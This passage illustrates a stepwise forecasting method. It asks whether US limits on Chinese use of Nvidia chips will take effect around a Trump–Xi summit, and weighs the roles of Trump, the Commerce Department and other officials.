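Suppose we want to forecast whether new American limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips will take effect in the month before the next meeting between Trump and Xi. A single actor who wanted a calm summit would wait, so the simple forecast is no. Trump can decide, and he was wary of angering China before his last trip. Lutnick's Commerce Department writes the rules, and he has reportedly been in no hurry. Bessent has criticised the department in public but can't write the rules himself, and Congress seldom passes anything in a month. Nobody with the power to change the answer seems likely to use it, so we can stop at the third step. We shouldn't be certain, because in November the White House ordered Commerce to act just before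 Trump left for Asia, though he backed away within hours. About 85 per cent for "no" seems reasonable.

Now suppose Trump orders the limits after the summit, and the question is whether they will be in force 60 days later. A single actor would carry out its decision, so the simple forecast is yes. This time the third step changes the answer, because Lutnick's department has to put the limits into force, and it reportedly held up similar curbs that Trump had approved three times. In June, when Trump insisted, it acted in a day. If there is a 40 per cent chance that Trump keeps pressing, a 90 per cent chance that the limits arrive on time if he does, and a 30 per cent chance if he doesn't, the forecast falls to 54 per cent. We had to add two people to the model, but we can leave out Sacks, Cairncross and Nvidia's lobbyists unless we think they would affect how hard Trump presses.

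If a new commerce secretary took over tomorrow, the forecast about the month before the summit would hardly change, but the forecast about the 60 days would need to be redone, starting with the new secretary's views on selling chips to China.
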